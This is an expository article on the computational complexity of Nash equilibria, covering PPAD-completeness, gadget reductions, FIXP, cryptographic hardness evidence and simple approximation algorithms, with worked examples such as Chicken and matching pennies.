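# Computing equilibria in non-cooperative games: worst-case complexity and practical solvers

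## Games, equilibria and what it means to compute one

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several players each choose what to do and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. Firms setting prices, bidders in an auction and poker players are all playing games. A game is non-cooperative if the players act independently, without forming coalitions or talking to each other first. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium.

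Economists use equilibria to predict how markets turn out, and engineers use them to decide how a poker program should bet or where an airport should send its patrols. Engineers have to compute an equilibrium before they can use it. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, argue that the difficulty of computing one matters to economists too, and they quote Kamal Jain's remark, "If your PC cannot find it, then neither can the market." Their reasoning is that most interpretations of an equilibrium involve someone working it out at some point, and a group of people is unlikely to do this faster than a machine could.

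### Games, strategies and regret

A normal-form game has n players, a finite set of actions Aᵢ for each player i, and a payoff uᵢ(a) to each player for every combination of actions a = (a₁, …, aₙ). All players choose at once, and the payoffs can be written as a table. Chicken is a small example, with payoffs from Aumann (1987), *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. Two drivers, Row and Column, speed towards the same crossing, and each can yield or dare. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

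| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A player may also randomise. A mixed strategy σᵢ is a probability distribution over the player's actions, so σᵢ(a) ≥ 0 for each action and the probabilities sum to 1. Its support is the set of actions that it actually uses:

supp(σᵢ) = {a : σᵢ(a) > 0}

Players randomise independently, so the probability of a combination of actions is the product of the separate probabilities, and a player's expected payoff is the average over the whole table:

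uᵢ(σ) = Σₐ σ₁(a₁) · … · σₙ(aₙ) · uᵢ(a)

Write σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i. A best response to σ₋ᵢ is a strategy that earns as much against it as any other strategy could:

uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) = maxₐ uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ)

The maximum runs over single actions only. This loses nothing, because the payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions and an average cannot exceed its largest term. A player's regret is the distance from a best response:

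rᵢ(σ) = maxₐ uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)

A Nash equilibrium is then a profile σ, meaning one strategy per player, with

rᵢ(σ) = 0 for every player i.

Nash also gave an equivalent condition that is easier to use in calculations. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when every action in each player's support (the actions played with positive probability) is a best response to the other players' strategies.

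### The three equilibria of Chicken

Two of the table's four cells are equilibria. If Row dares and Column yields, Row would drop from 7 to 6 by switching and Column from 2 to 0, so neither switches. By symmetry, the cell where Row yields and Column dares is also an equilibrium. The other two cells are not equilibria. If both drivers yield, either gains 1 by daring instead (7 rather than 6), and if both dare, either gains 2 by yielding.

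There is one more, in mixed strategies. Suppose Column yields with probability q. Row earns 6q + 2(1 − q) by yielding and 7q by daring. If Row is to use both actions, the support test requires these to be equal:

6q + 2(1 − q) = 7q, so q = 2/3.

The same calculation with the roles exchanged shows that Row also yields with probability 2/3. Each driver then expects 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine. Oddly, in a mixed equilibrium like this one, Row's payoffs determine Column's probability. Column earns 14/3 from either action, so he has no reason of his own to prefer 2/3, but it is the only probability that keeps Row indifferent. If one driver certainly yields, the other's only best reply is to dare, and if one certainly dares, the other's only best reply is to yield. No equilibrium therefore has just one driver randomising, and the list of three is complete.

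If each driver uses a separate program to compute an equilibrium, Row's program may find the one in which Row dares and Column yields, while Column's finds the one in which Column dares and Row yields. Both programs are correct, but when each driver plays their part of the equilibrium their own program found, both dare and get 0.

Nash called a game solvable only when its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that replacing one player's strategy in an equilibrium with that player's strategy from another equilibrium always gives an equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, always have this property. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2017) explains that all equilibria of such a game also give a player the same payoff, so it does not matter which one a program returns. In other games it can matter a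 great deal. In one of Nash's "unsolvable" examples, two players get 1 each if they match and lose 10 each if they don't. For another, he remarked that empirical tests showed a tendency towards one particular equilibrium, which the definition of equilibrium does not explain. In Roughgarden's example, two friends want to meet in Manhattan but have not agreed where, and meeting at any intersection is an equilibrium.

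Aumann further argued that Row plays her part of an equilibrium only if she believes Column will play his, while Column's reason for playing his is a belief about Row. To many people this reasoning will look circular, even in a game with a single equilibrium. His remedy was the correlated equilibrium, in which players follow private recommendations from a common source. For general games, even a perfect solver only computes an equilibrium, and getting separate agents to play the same one remains a separate problem.

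### Approximate equilibria

Numerical methods rarely hit a regret of exactly zero, so most of the subject works with a tolerance. Scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. A profile is an ε-approximate equilibrium if

rᵢ(σ) ≤ ε for every player i.

At ε = 1 every strategy profile meets the condition, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, because nobody can gain more than the whole range of payoffs. In Chicken, each driver would gain 1 by daring when both yield, so dividing the payoffs by 7 to scale them makes mutual yielding a 1/7-approximate equilibrium (about 0.14). None of the three exact equilibria is very close to it, and in the nearest one each driver dares a third of the time. A small ε therefore means that nobody can gain much by changing strategy, but it doesn't guarantee that an exact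 equilibrium is nearby.

Papers also combine players' regrets differently. *When Are We Near Nash?* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports the largest regret of any player and calls it the NashGap, while *The Right Solver at the Right Time* (2026) adds the two players' regrets together and scales payoffs to run from −1 to 1. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for two players, the sum is at least the largest regret and at most twice it. This factor of two is harmless in a theorem, but even on the same payoff scale, two papers that both report a gap of 10⁻⁵ may have largest regrets that differ by up to a factor of two.

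### What an algorithm receives and returns

In the standard set-up, which Deng and colleagues describe, the input is the complete payoff table, with each payoff written as a fraction whose numerator and denominator are in binary. The output is a list of action probabilities for each player, also written as fractions. The algorithm has to find only one equilibrium, which need not be a good one.

An algorithm can return an exact equilibrium of a two-player game with whole-number payoffs because, as Roughgarden notes, such a game always has one whose probabilities are fractions of modest length. This is not always possible with three players. Nash analysed a simplified three-player poker game, with one-card hands and only high and low cards, and found a single equilibrium. In it the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308. No fraction equals that number,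 so an algorithm that returns fractions can in general only approximate an equilibrium when there are three or more players.

Checking a proposed equilibrium is easy. The check computes each player's regret, which is the highest expected payoff of any action against the others' strategies minus the payoff the player currently expects. If both drivers in Chicken yield half the time, yielding earns 4, daring earns 3.5 and the mixture earns 3.75, so the regret is 0.25, or about 0.036 after scaling. For two players with m actions each, the main work is about 2m² multiplications, or two million when each player has a thousand actions. The same check works for much larger games. Li and Huang note that in a game with successive moves, it takes one backward pass over the game per player, about as much work as a single iteration of a typical solver.

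Nash's existence proof is little help in finding an equilibrium. Nash defined a map that takes any profile and shifts each player's probability towards actions that would do better than the player's current average payoff. A profile that the map leaves unchanged is an equilibrium, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a profile exists. In Chicken, starting from the half-and-half profile, the map moves the probability of yielding from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to about 0.63, and further applications slowly approach 2/3. Brouwer's theorem does not guarantee this convergence in other games, because it proves that a fixed point exists without showing how to find it.

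In a two-player game, one can always find an equilibrium by trying every pair of supports, where a player's support is the set of actions they use with positive probability. For each pair, linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints that computers solve quickly, find the probabilities if an equilibrium with those supports exists. Chicken has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, a game with ten actions per player has about a million, and one with fifty has about 10³⁰. Better methods exist, but no known method avoids this kind of growth on every game. The problem is complete for a class called PPAD, which means roughly that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a family of other problems for which none is known.

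### What worst-case running time promises

"Fast" has a precise meaning in that sentence. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there are fixed constants c and k such that, on every input of N bits, it stops within

c · Nᵏ steps.

With k = 3, doubling the input multiplies the time by at most eight. The work in the support search grows exponentially. Adding one action for each player multiplies it by four, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about five more actions per player in the same time.

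A polynomial-time algorithm must meet its time bound on every input, including games designed to make it slow. A single family of ever-larger games on which the running time outgrows every polynomial is therefore enough to disqualify an algorithm, however quickly it handles all other games. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, the classic method for two-player games, is not polynomial-time for this reason. Polynomial time also doesn't guarantee that an algorithm is practical, since a bound of N¹⁰⁰ is polynomial but useless. An exponential-time algorithm, meanwhile, may be fast enough for games of the size that someone needs to solve.

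### The size of the table

The promise also depends on what counts as the input. A table for n players with m actions each holds one payoff per player for each of the mⁿ combinations, which is

n · mⁿ numbers.

A payoff table for two players with a thousand actions each has two million entries. For ten players with ten actions each, it has 10 × 10¹⁰ = 10¹¹ entries, and an eleventh player would increase that more than tenfold. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of such a table is still impractical, because even reading the input takes too long. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden made this point when they wrote that many problems about multiplayer games are easy "for the wrong reason".

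Their answer is that nobody describes an interesting game that way in the first place. A real interaction has structure, and a compact description records only the structure:

- In a graphical game a network connects the players, and each player's payoff depends only on the neighbours' actions. If each of ten players has two neighbours and ten actions, 10 × 10³ = 10,000 numbers suffice where the table needs 10¹¹.
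- In a polymatrix game each player plays a separate two-player game against every other player, uses the same action in all of them, and adds up the results. The same ten players need 9,000 numbers.
- In a symmetric game the players are indistinguishable and only head-counts matter. A hundred players with three actions each need about 15,000 numbers, against some 10⁴⁹ for the table.

Games with successive moves are represented in extensive form, as a tree of moves in which the positions that a player cannot tell apart are grouped into information sets. A poker player who does not see the opponent's cards, for example, is in one information set for all the hands that the opponent might hold. In the normal-form version of such a game, a single action is a complete plan for every information set. A player with 20 information sets and two choices at each has 2²⁰ plans, over a million, but 20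 probabilities are enough to describe the player's behaviour. Nash used this shorter description in his three-player poker game. He worked with what he called behaviour parameters, the probability of each act in each situation, and had four unknowns left after eliminating the hopeless ones.

An algorithm that takes time proportional to the size of the full payoff table counts as fast when the table is the input, but as exponentially slow when the input is a compact description such as a small graph. Even checking an equilibrium, the easy half of the problem, needs some care, because one must compute the expected payoffs without writing out every combination of actions. For polymatrix games, this only requires adding up the pairwise expectations, but for other classes Papadimitriou and Roughgarden had to find a separate method.

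### Two ways of judging the same problem

A hardness theorem about equilibria covers a whole class of games as they grow, and it holds if no algorithm is fast on every game in the class. People who build solvers judge them on the instances at hand. *The Right Solver at the Right Time* describes a method that switches between iterative algorithms during a run and measures progress by the Nash gap on the game being solved. Li and Huang ran sixteen solvers on 64 variants of Leduc, a miniature poker game, and brought the gap down to 10⁻⁵ in 89% of the variants, although the general problem is PPAD-complete. Both results can be true because a class that is hard in the worst case can still contain many easy games. In 2023, Li and colleagues described a widening gap between theoretical results and practical performance. This raises the questions of which features make a game easy, how far good results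 on test games can be trusted to carry over to the next one, and what the designer of a bidding agent or a patrol schedule should conclude from a worst-case theorem.

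## Why finding an exact Nash equilibrium is hard in the worst case

Researchers usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, whether or not it can find them quickly. The standard example is SAT, where the input is a logical formula and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy it or to report that none exist. Every problem in NP reduces to SAT, meaning that a fast program can translate any instance of the problem into a formula and translate the answer back. A polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, so P would equal NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

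Finding an equilibrium is almost certainly not NP-complete, even though checking one is easy. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) sets out the argument, which is due to Nimrod Megiddo. Suppose a fast program could turn every formula into a game where any equilibrium shows whether the formula has a solution. Every game has an equilibrium, so every formula without a solution would have a short proof that it has none. A sceptic could check the equilibrium and read off the answer. This would mean that NP = coNP, which complexity theorists consider nearly as unlikely as P = NP.

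Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou therefore defined a class, TFNP, for problems that always have a solution that is easy to check. It also includes factoring whole numbers. Because nobody knows a hardest problem for all of TFNP, researchers sort its problems by the reason a solution must exist, which for Nash equilibria is a fact about paths.

### The end-of-line problem

Take a finite graph of nodes joined by arrows, in which each node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. Such a graph can only consist of paths, loops and isolated nodes. If a node has an arrow out and none in, a path starts there, and that path must end somewhere. Here is one with eight nodes, labelled by three-bit strings:

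- 000 → 001 → 011 → 010
- 100 → 101
- 110 and 111, with no arrows

Given the start 000, the task is to find any other end of a path. Three answers are correct: 010, where the path from 000 stops, and 100 and 101, the two ends of the other path.

This is trivial for eight nodes. In the end-of-line problem the graph has 2ⁿ nodes, one for each n-bit string, and nobody writes it down. The input is a pair of small circuits, S and P, which propose a successor S(x) and a predecessor P(x) for any node x. An arrow runs from x to y exactly when S(x) = y and P(y) = x. The string of n zeros, 0ⁿ, has an arrow out and none in, and the task is to find a node x with

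P(S(x)) ≠ x, or S(P(x)) ≠ x and x ≠ 0ⁿ.

The first condition means that no arrow leaves x, and the second that none enters it. One can always follow the path from 0ⁿ to its end, but with n = 100 it may have 10³⁰ nodes, and at a billion steps a second this would take about 40 trillion years. The circuits make it easy to find a node's neighbours, but they provide no obvious shortcut to the end of the path.

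PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument on directed graphs", is the class of search problems that reduce to end-of-line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in the class and end-of-line also reduces to it, so a fast algorithm for either problem would give one for the other. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) proves that finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. With three or more players, the exact probabilities may be irrational, so the theorem covers ε-approximate equilibria, where ε is part of the input and can be exponentially small. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) gives the full proof for three players.

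### From a game to a path

The proof that equilibrium-finding belongs to PPAD starts from Nash's map, the one that shifts each player's probability towards better actions. Write gᵢ(a) = max(0, uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)) for what player i would gain by switching to action a. The map replaces each probability σᵢ(a) by

(σᵢ(a) + gᵢ(a)) / (1 + Σ_b gᵢ(b)).

A profile that the map barely moves is an approximate equilibrium, so the question is how to find a nearly fixed point.

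When two players have two actions each, a profile is a point in a square. A shorter article by the same three researchers, also titled *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, explains this case. It divides the square into tiny triangles and colours each corner by the direction in which the map moves it: yellow for up and to the right, blue for roughly left, and red for roughly down. The map never moves a point out of the square, so the bottom edge has no red corners, the left edge has no blue ones, and the top and right edges have no yellow ones. If a triangle has all three colours, the map moves its corners in conflicting directions. The map cannot change much over so short a distance, so it must barely move any of the three.

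Sperner's lemma (1928) guarantees that a three-coloured triangle exists. Its proof is a walk in which each triangle is a room and each side with one red and one yellow end is a door. A room with a door has exactly two doors if its third corner is red or yellow, and one if it is blue. Doors to the outside can only be on the left edge, and a small change to the border leaves just one of them. The walk enters there and leaves each room by its other door, if it has one. No room has more than two doors, so the walk never returns to a room it has left, and there is no other way out of the square. It must therefore stop in a room with a single door, which has all three colours.

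The rooms are the nodes of an end-of-line graph, the doors are its arrows, and finding a room's neighbours takes only a few evaluations of Nash's map. The difficulty is the number of rooms, which quadruples with each extra binary digit of precision, and in larger games the square becomes a space with many dimensions. For exact equilibria of two-player games, Papadimitriou instead used the path that the Lemke–Howson algorithm follows.

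### From a path to a game

So far this only shows that a fast end-of-line algorithm would find equilibria. For hardness one needs the converse, a way to hide any end-of-line graph inside a game so that every equilibrium gives away an end. The construction of Daskalakis and colleagues goes through a cube. They divide the unit cube into tiny cubelets and give each one a colour, which stands for one of four small displacements:

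(α, 0, 0), (0, α, 0), (0, 0, α), (−α, −α, −α).

The four colours' displacements cancel when mixed equally, but no mixture of three or fewer is zero. A continuous function that blends the displacements of neighbouring cubelets can therefore have a fixed point only where all four colours meet.

The construction then fills the interior with the last colour and runs wires through it that follow the arrows of the graph, visiting a site for each node. The other three colours insulate the wires. Along a wire's length, the insulation separates it from the background, so all four colours meet only where a wire begins or stops, except at the known start, where the border colours prevent it. Finding the colour of a given cubelet takes only a few calls to S and P, not the whole graph. The third dimension gives the wires room to pass each other. In two dimensions they have to cross, and Chen and Deng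 later solved this by reconnecting the wires at each crossing, which changes which start leads to which end but creates no new ends.

The remaining step is to turn a function into a game. The function is a long calculation made of additions, multiplications by constants and comparisons, so it is enough to build small games that perform these operations. Each player has two actions, 0 and 1, and the player's probability of playing 1 represents a number.

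### The addition gadget, checked

Take players 1, 2 and 3, who hold p₁, p₂ and p₃, and a fourth player, the referee, who plays 1 with probability r. The aim is to choose payoffs so that p₃ = min(p₁ + p₂, 1) in every equilibrium. The payoffs are:

- If the referee plays 0, the referee earns 1 for each of players 1 and 2 who plays 1.
- If the referee plays 1, the referee earns 1 when player 3 plays 1, and nothing otherwise.
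- Player 3 earns 1 for choosing a different action from the referee, and nothing for choosing the same one.

The expected payoffs are then as follows.

| | From playing 0 | From playing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Referee** | p₁ + p₂ | p₃ |
| **Player 3** | r | 1 − r |

Suppose p₃ > p₁ + p₂. Then the referee earns strictly more from playing 1, so r = 1. Player 3 now earns 0 from playing 1 and 1 from playing 0, so p₃ = 0. This contradicts p₃ > p₁ + p₂ ≥ 0.

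Suppose instead that p₃ < min(p₁ + p₂, 1). The referee earns strictly more from playing 0, so r = 0. Player 3 then earns 1 from playing 1 and 0 from playing 0, so p₃ = 1, which contradicts p₃ < 1.

The only remaining possibility is p₃ = min(p₁ + p₂, 1), and it does give an equilibrium. With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.3, player 3 plays 1 with probability 0.5, which makes the referee indifferent. The referee plays 0 and 1 with equal probability, which makes player 3 indifferent too, so neither can gain by switching. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.7, the referee always plays 0 and player 3 always plays 1, so p₃ = 1.

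The gadget doesn't depend on the payoffs of players 1 and 2, so other gadgets can set p₁ and p₂, and p₃ can feed into further gadgets. Daskalakis and colleagues show that if players use only actions whose payoffs are within ε of their best one, p₃ is still within ε of the right answer. Rewarding the referee for playing 0 only when players 1 and 2 both play 1 makes the gadget multiply, so that p₃ = p₁p₂. Similar changes give subtraction, copying and constants.

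### Closing the loop

The mixed strategies of three players represent the coordinates of a point in the cube. A network of gadgets computes where the function sends that point, and copying gadgets force the same three players to represent the result. In equilibrium the point must equal its image, so it is a fixed point, and its position identifies an end of a line.

The gadget that tests whether x is larger than y can output anything when the two are equal, and no gadget can avoid this flaw. Suppose one reliably output 1 when x ≥ 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and another gadget set x to 1 minus that output. Then x ≥ 1/2 would force x to be 0, and x < 1/2 would force x to be 1, so the game would have no equilibrium, contrary to Nash's theorem. Daskalakis and colleagues work around this by computing the function at many points close to the one they want and averaging the results, so that the few points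 with faulty comparisons have little effect.

The result is a graphical game with a short description but so many players that its full payoff table would be far too large to write out. The last step replaces these players with three "lawyers", each representing a third of them. A lawyer with m clients has 2m actions, each of which names a client and that client's move, and earns what the client would earn. No two clients of the same lawyer affect each other or the same third player, so the lawyer never has a conflict of interest. Lawyers might still favour clients with higher payoffs, so they also play a high-stakes kind of matching pennies in which each must spread their probability almost evenly over their clients. With only three players, the new game has a payoff table small enough to write out.

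### From Papadimitriou's class to two players

Papadimitriou introduced PPAD in 1991 and published the journal version in 1994. He proved that the class contains the two-player equilibrium problem and that finding approximate fixed points in three dimensions is PPAD-complete, but he left open whether finding an equilibrium is also complete. In 2005 Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved completeness for games with four or more players. Chen and Deng, and separately Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, soon extended the result to three players.

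Many researchers expected the two-player case to be easier. A two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, and linear programming could already solve two-player zero-sum games. Some of the work leading up to the proof included a conjecture that a polynomial-time algorithm existed. A few months later, Chen and Deng proved that finding an equilibrium in a two-player game is also PPAD-complete.

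The construction never needs to multiply two players' numbers, only to multiply a number by a constant. In a gadget that multiplies two players' numbers, the referee's payoff depends jointly on both players, so all three need separate lawyers. In the addition gadget, the referee's payoff is a sum of payments that each depend on one other player. Two lawyers are therefore enough, one for the players who hold numbers and one for the referees.

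Chen and colleagues also showed that the problem stays PPAD-complete when the allowed regret ε is 1/n^c for any fixed c > 0, where n is the number of actions. So no algorithm can run in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. Larger errors, such as a constant regret of 0.01, need a different argument.

### Irrational equilibria and the class FIXP

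Multiplication also explains why exact equilibria are harder to find with three players than with two. In a two-player game, once the supports are fixed, the equations that make a player indifferent are linear in the other player's probabilities, like 6q + 2(1 − q) = 7q in Chicken. Linear equations with fractional coefficients have solutions in fractions. With three players, a player's expected payoff involves products of the other two players' probabilities, so the equations can be quadratic or of higher degree.

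We can build such an equation from the gadgets. They copy a player's number p, multiply the two copies, subtract the product from 1, and force p to equal the result. In equilibrium p = 1 − p², and the only solution between 0 and 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, which is irrational. The lawyer construction then turns this into a three-player game. Irrational equilibria also arise naturally, as in the simple poker game where Nash found √321.

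Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class FIXP, which contains the search problems of finding an exact fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations, including the product of two variables. Without such products, the class is exactly PPAD. Finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is complete for FIXP, as Hansen and Nie (2026) recount in *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria*. The related class FIXPₐ contains the problem of finding fractions within a distance ε of an exact equilibrium.

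Getting close to an exact equilibrium is a much stronger requirement than having small regret. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that a profile in a three-player game can have exponentially small regret and still be as far as possible from every exact equilibrium. They also showed that getting close to an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding which of two sums of square roots is larger, a problem not known to be in NP. These results don't matter to someone who only needs a profile with small regret, for which PPAD is the relevant class.

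### How good is the evidence that PPAD is hard?

Nobody has proved that PPAD contains a hard problem. The oldest evidence that it does is decades of failed attempts to find fast algorithms for fixed points and equilibria. Further evidence comes from a 1989 proof by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis that an algorithm which can only evaluate a function, without access to the program that computes it, needs exponentially many evaluations to find an approximate fixed point, even in two dimensions. But an algorithm for the end-of-line problem receives the circuits as input and might exploit them.

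Cryptography gives evidence that covers such algorithms too. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026) trace this line of work in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*. The idea is to take a long computation that nobody knows how to shorten and make each of its states a node on a line, with a way for anyone to check that a state is the i-th one. Without this check, an algorithm could make up a false state and present it as an end. With it, reaching the end of the line means completing the computation.

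In 2015 Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen built such lines from indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong assumption about how well one can scramble a program. Later work relied on more standard assumptions:

- Iterated squaring is the assumption that there is no shortcut for squaring a number over and over modulo a large number of unknown factorisation.
- Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of solving linear equations with small random errors added. Bitansky and others combined it with iterated squaring in 2022, and Chen, Freitag and colleagues (2025), in *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness*, combined it with an assumption about computations that use little memory.
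- The short integer solution problem asks for a small combination of given vectors that cancels out modulo a number. Choudhuri based PPAD-hardness on it in 2026, without any need for public-key encryption.

These results cover average-case as well as worst-case hardness. Under the assumptions, a program can generate end-of-line instances that are hard almost every time, and the reduction turns them into hard games. Those games consist of thousands of gadgets, though, and their hardness is little evidence of how hard it is to solve an auction or a hand of poker.

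In *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model*, Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2026) prove a hardness result for PPAD that needs no unproved assumption, but only in an idealised model where everyone can query the same perfectly random function. In this model, any algorithm that makes polynomially many queries almost never solves their PPAD instances. It is still open whether a standard cryptographic assumption can replace the random function.

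Some researchers assume PPAD-ETH, the conjecture that end-of-line on an input of length M takes time close to 2^M. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ PPAD and gives more precise lower bounds. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (October 2026) still uses it.

These hardness results are conditional. PPAD lies between P and NP, so if P = NP, every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm and the results no longer imply that equilibria are hard to find. Even if P ≠ NP, end-of-line could still have a fast algorithm. Goldberg acknowledged in 2011 that PPAD-completeness is therefore weaker evidence of hardness than NP-hardness, and added that researchers then knew only a handful of PPAD-complete problems, compared with thousands of NP-complete ones. Cryptographic results have since strengthened the case for hardness, but they also rest on conjectures.

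This has not changed as of late 2026, despite a run of famous proofs by AI systems. On 24 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, about four hours apart, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). The result concerns computing polynomials by additions and multiplications, and does not settle P versus NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a 3 December post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that P versus NP is still open and that he expects no proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. He added that P = NP could come with an algorithm too slow to use. In that case, the theorems about equilibria would no longer be evidence that equilibria are hard to compute, but solvers would be no faster.

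### Asking for a particular equilibrium

The argument against NP-completeness depends on the fact that an equilibrium always exists. It no longer applies when one asks for an equilibrium with a chosen property, because there may be none. Gilboa and Zemel (1989) and Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved that many such questions about two-player games are NP-complete, including whether some equilibrium gives the players at least a certain total payoff and whether some equilibrium uses a given action.

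A small game shows how this can happen. Fortnow's example of an NP-complete problem is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. The game for finding k such users has two players, who each name a user. Both get 2 if they name the same user, 1 if they name two friends, and 0 if they name strangers. Instead of naming a user, a player may guess whom the other will name. If the guess is correct, the guesser gains k + 1 and the other player loses k + 1. In all other cases involving a guess, both get 0.

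If k mutual friends exist, both players can name one of them at random. Each then expects a payoff of (2 + (k − 1))/k = 1 + 1/k. A guess is right one time in k and also earns (k + 1)/k on average, while naming an outsider earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium, with a total payoff of 2 + 2/k.

No equilibrium can do better. Suppose the players only name people and each expects V. Guessing must not earn more than V, so neither player names anybody with probability above V/(k + 1). They therefore name the same person with at most that probability, which gives

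V ≤ 1 + V/(k + 1), and hence V ≤ 1 + 1/k.

Equality requires both players to choose evenly among the same k people, all of whom are friends with one another. Guesses only move money between the players, so they cannot raise the total. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff could therefore be used to determine whether such a group exists, and so to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. This result is stronger evidence of hardness than PPAD-completeness because it assumes only that P ≠ NP.

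Some selection rules are milder, such as requiring a positive index, a common condition for an equilibrium to count as stable. In a two-player game without ties of a certain kind, every equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, and the indices add up to +1. In Chicken, the two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other yields have index +1, and the mixed one has −1. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding an equilibrium of index +1 is as hard as the version of end-of-line that accepts only the stopping point of a path, not another start. That problem is at least as hard as end-of-line and possibly harder, but a solution always exists, so Megiddo's argument still applies.

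In a quasi-strict equilibrium, every player uses all of their best responses with positive probability. Every two-player game has one, and Hansen and Nie proved that finding one is PPAD-complete, so it is no harder than finding an arbitrary Nash equilibrium. Games with three or more players may have none, and deciding whether one exists is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

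## How good an approximate equilibrium can be found quickly

Payoffs again run from 0 to 1. The PPAD-completeness theorem for two-player games does not apply when a fixed regret, such as 0.1, is acceptable in games of every size. For any such tolerance, one algorithm takes much less than exponential time in theory. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for tolerances of about 0.31 and above, and there is good evidence that none exists for very small fixed tolerances.

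### Small supports are enough

Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved in 2003 that every two-player game has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which both players use few actions. Their proof relies on the fact that a modest random sample is enough to estimate an average, as in an opinion poll.

Take an exact equilibrium of a game with n actions per player, and let v be Row's expected payoff in it. Draw k actions at random from Column's equilibrium strategy, allowing repeats, and let Column play each draw with probability 1/k. Do the same for Row. Against Column's sampled strategy, each of Row's actions earns the average of k independent draws between 0 and 1, and the expected value of this average is what the action earned before. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, limits the probability that it is off by more than ε/2 to

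2 · exp(−kε²/2).

Suppose that none of the 2n actions is off by more than ε/2. In the exact equilibrium, no action earned Row more than v, and every action in her support earned exactly v. Now no action earns more than v + ε/2, and every action she uses earns at least v − ε/2, so her regret is at most ε. The same goes for Column. The probability that some action is off by more is below 1 if

4n · exp(−kε²/2) < 1, that is, k > 2 ln(4n)/ε².

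So for such a k, at least one sample must work. The original theorem has a larger constant, requiring k ≥ 12 ln n/ε².

Drawing the sample requires already having an equilibrium, but an algorithm can instead try every possible sample. Each player has at most nᵏ of them, and checking the regrets of a pair is easy. Since k is proportional to ln n/ε², the search takes about n^(c · log n/ε²) steps for some constant c. For fixed ε this is quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only logarithmically with the size of the game.

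This is no basis for a practical program. With n = 1000 and ε = 0.1, the original bound is

12 × 6.91/0.01 ≈ 8,290,

and the tighter one derived above is about 1,660. Each player has only 1,000 actions, so neither bound restricts the support at all, and trying every sample would take longer than trying every pair of supports. The original bound drops below n only at about 11,200 actions, when the search is far too large anyway. A generous tolerance doesn't help much. For ε = 0.5 and n = 1000, k = 67 is enough, but each player then has more than 10¹⁰⁷ possible samples.

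### One half in three steps

There is a much easier way to guarantee a regret of 0.5. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou found this algorithm in 2006:

1. Pick any action i for Row.
2. Find Column's best response j to i.
3. Find Row's best response k to j.

Row then plays i and k with probability 1/2 each, and Column plays j.

Column's strategy j is a best response to i, so he has no regret when Row plays i. When she plays k, he could gain at most 1 by switching, and she plays k half the time, so his regret is at most 1/2. Row's best response to j is k, which she already plays half the time. Her regret is therefore half the difference between what k and i earn against j, which is also at most 1/2.

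With a thousand actions per player, the algorithm reads only 2,000 of the table's two million numbers. Matching pennies shows that a better proof can't improve its guarantee. Each player shows heads or tails, and Row earns 1 if they match, while Column earns 1 if they don't. If Row starts with heads, Column's best response is tails, and Row's best response to that is tails. The algorithm then has Row mix heads and tails evenly while Column always shows tails. Row earns 1/2 on average but could earn 1 by always showing tails, and this gap is as large as the guarantee allows.

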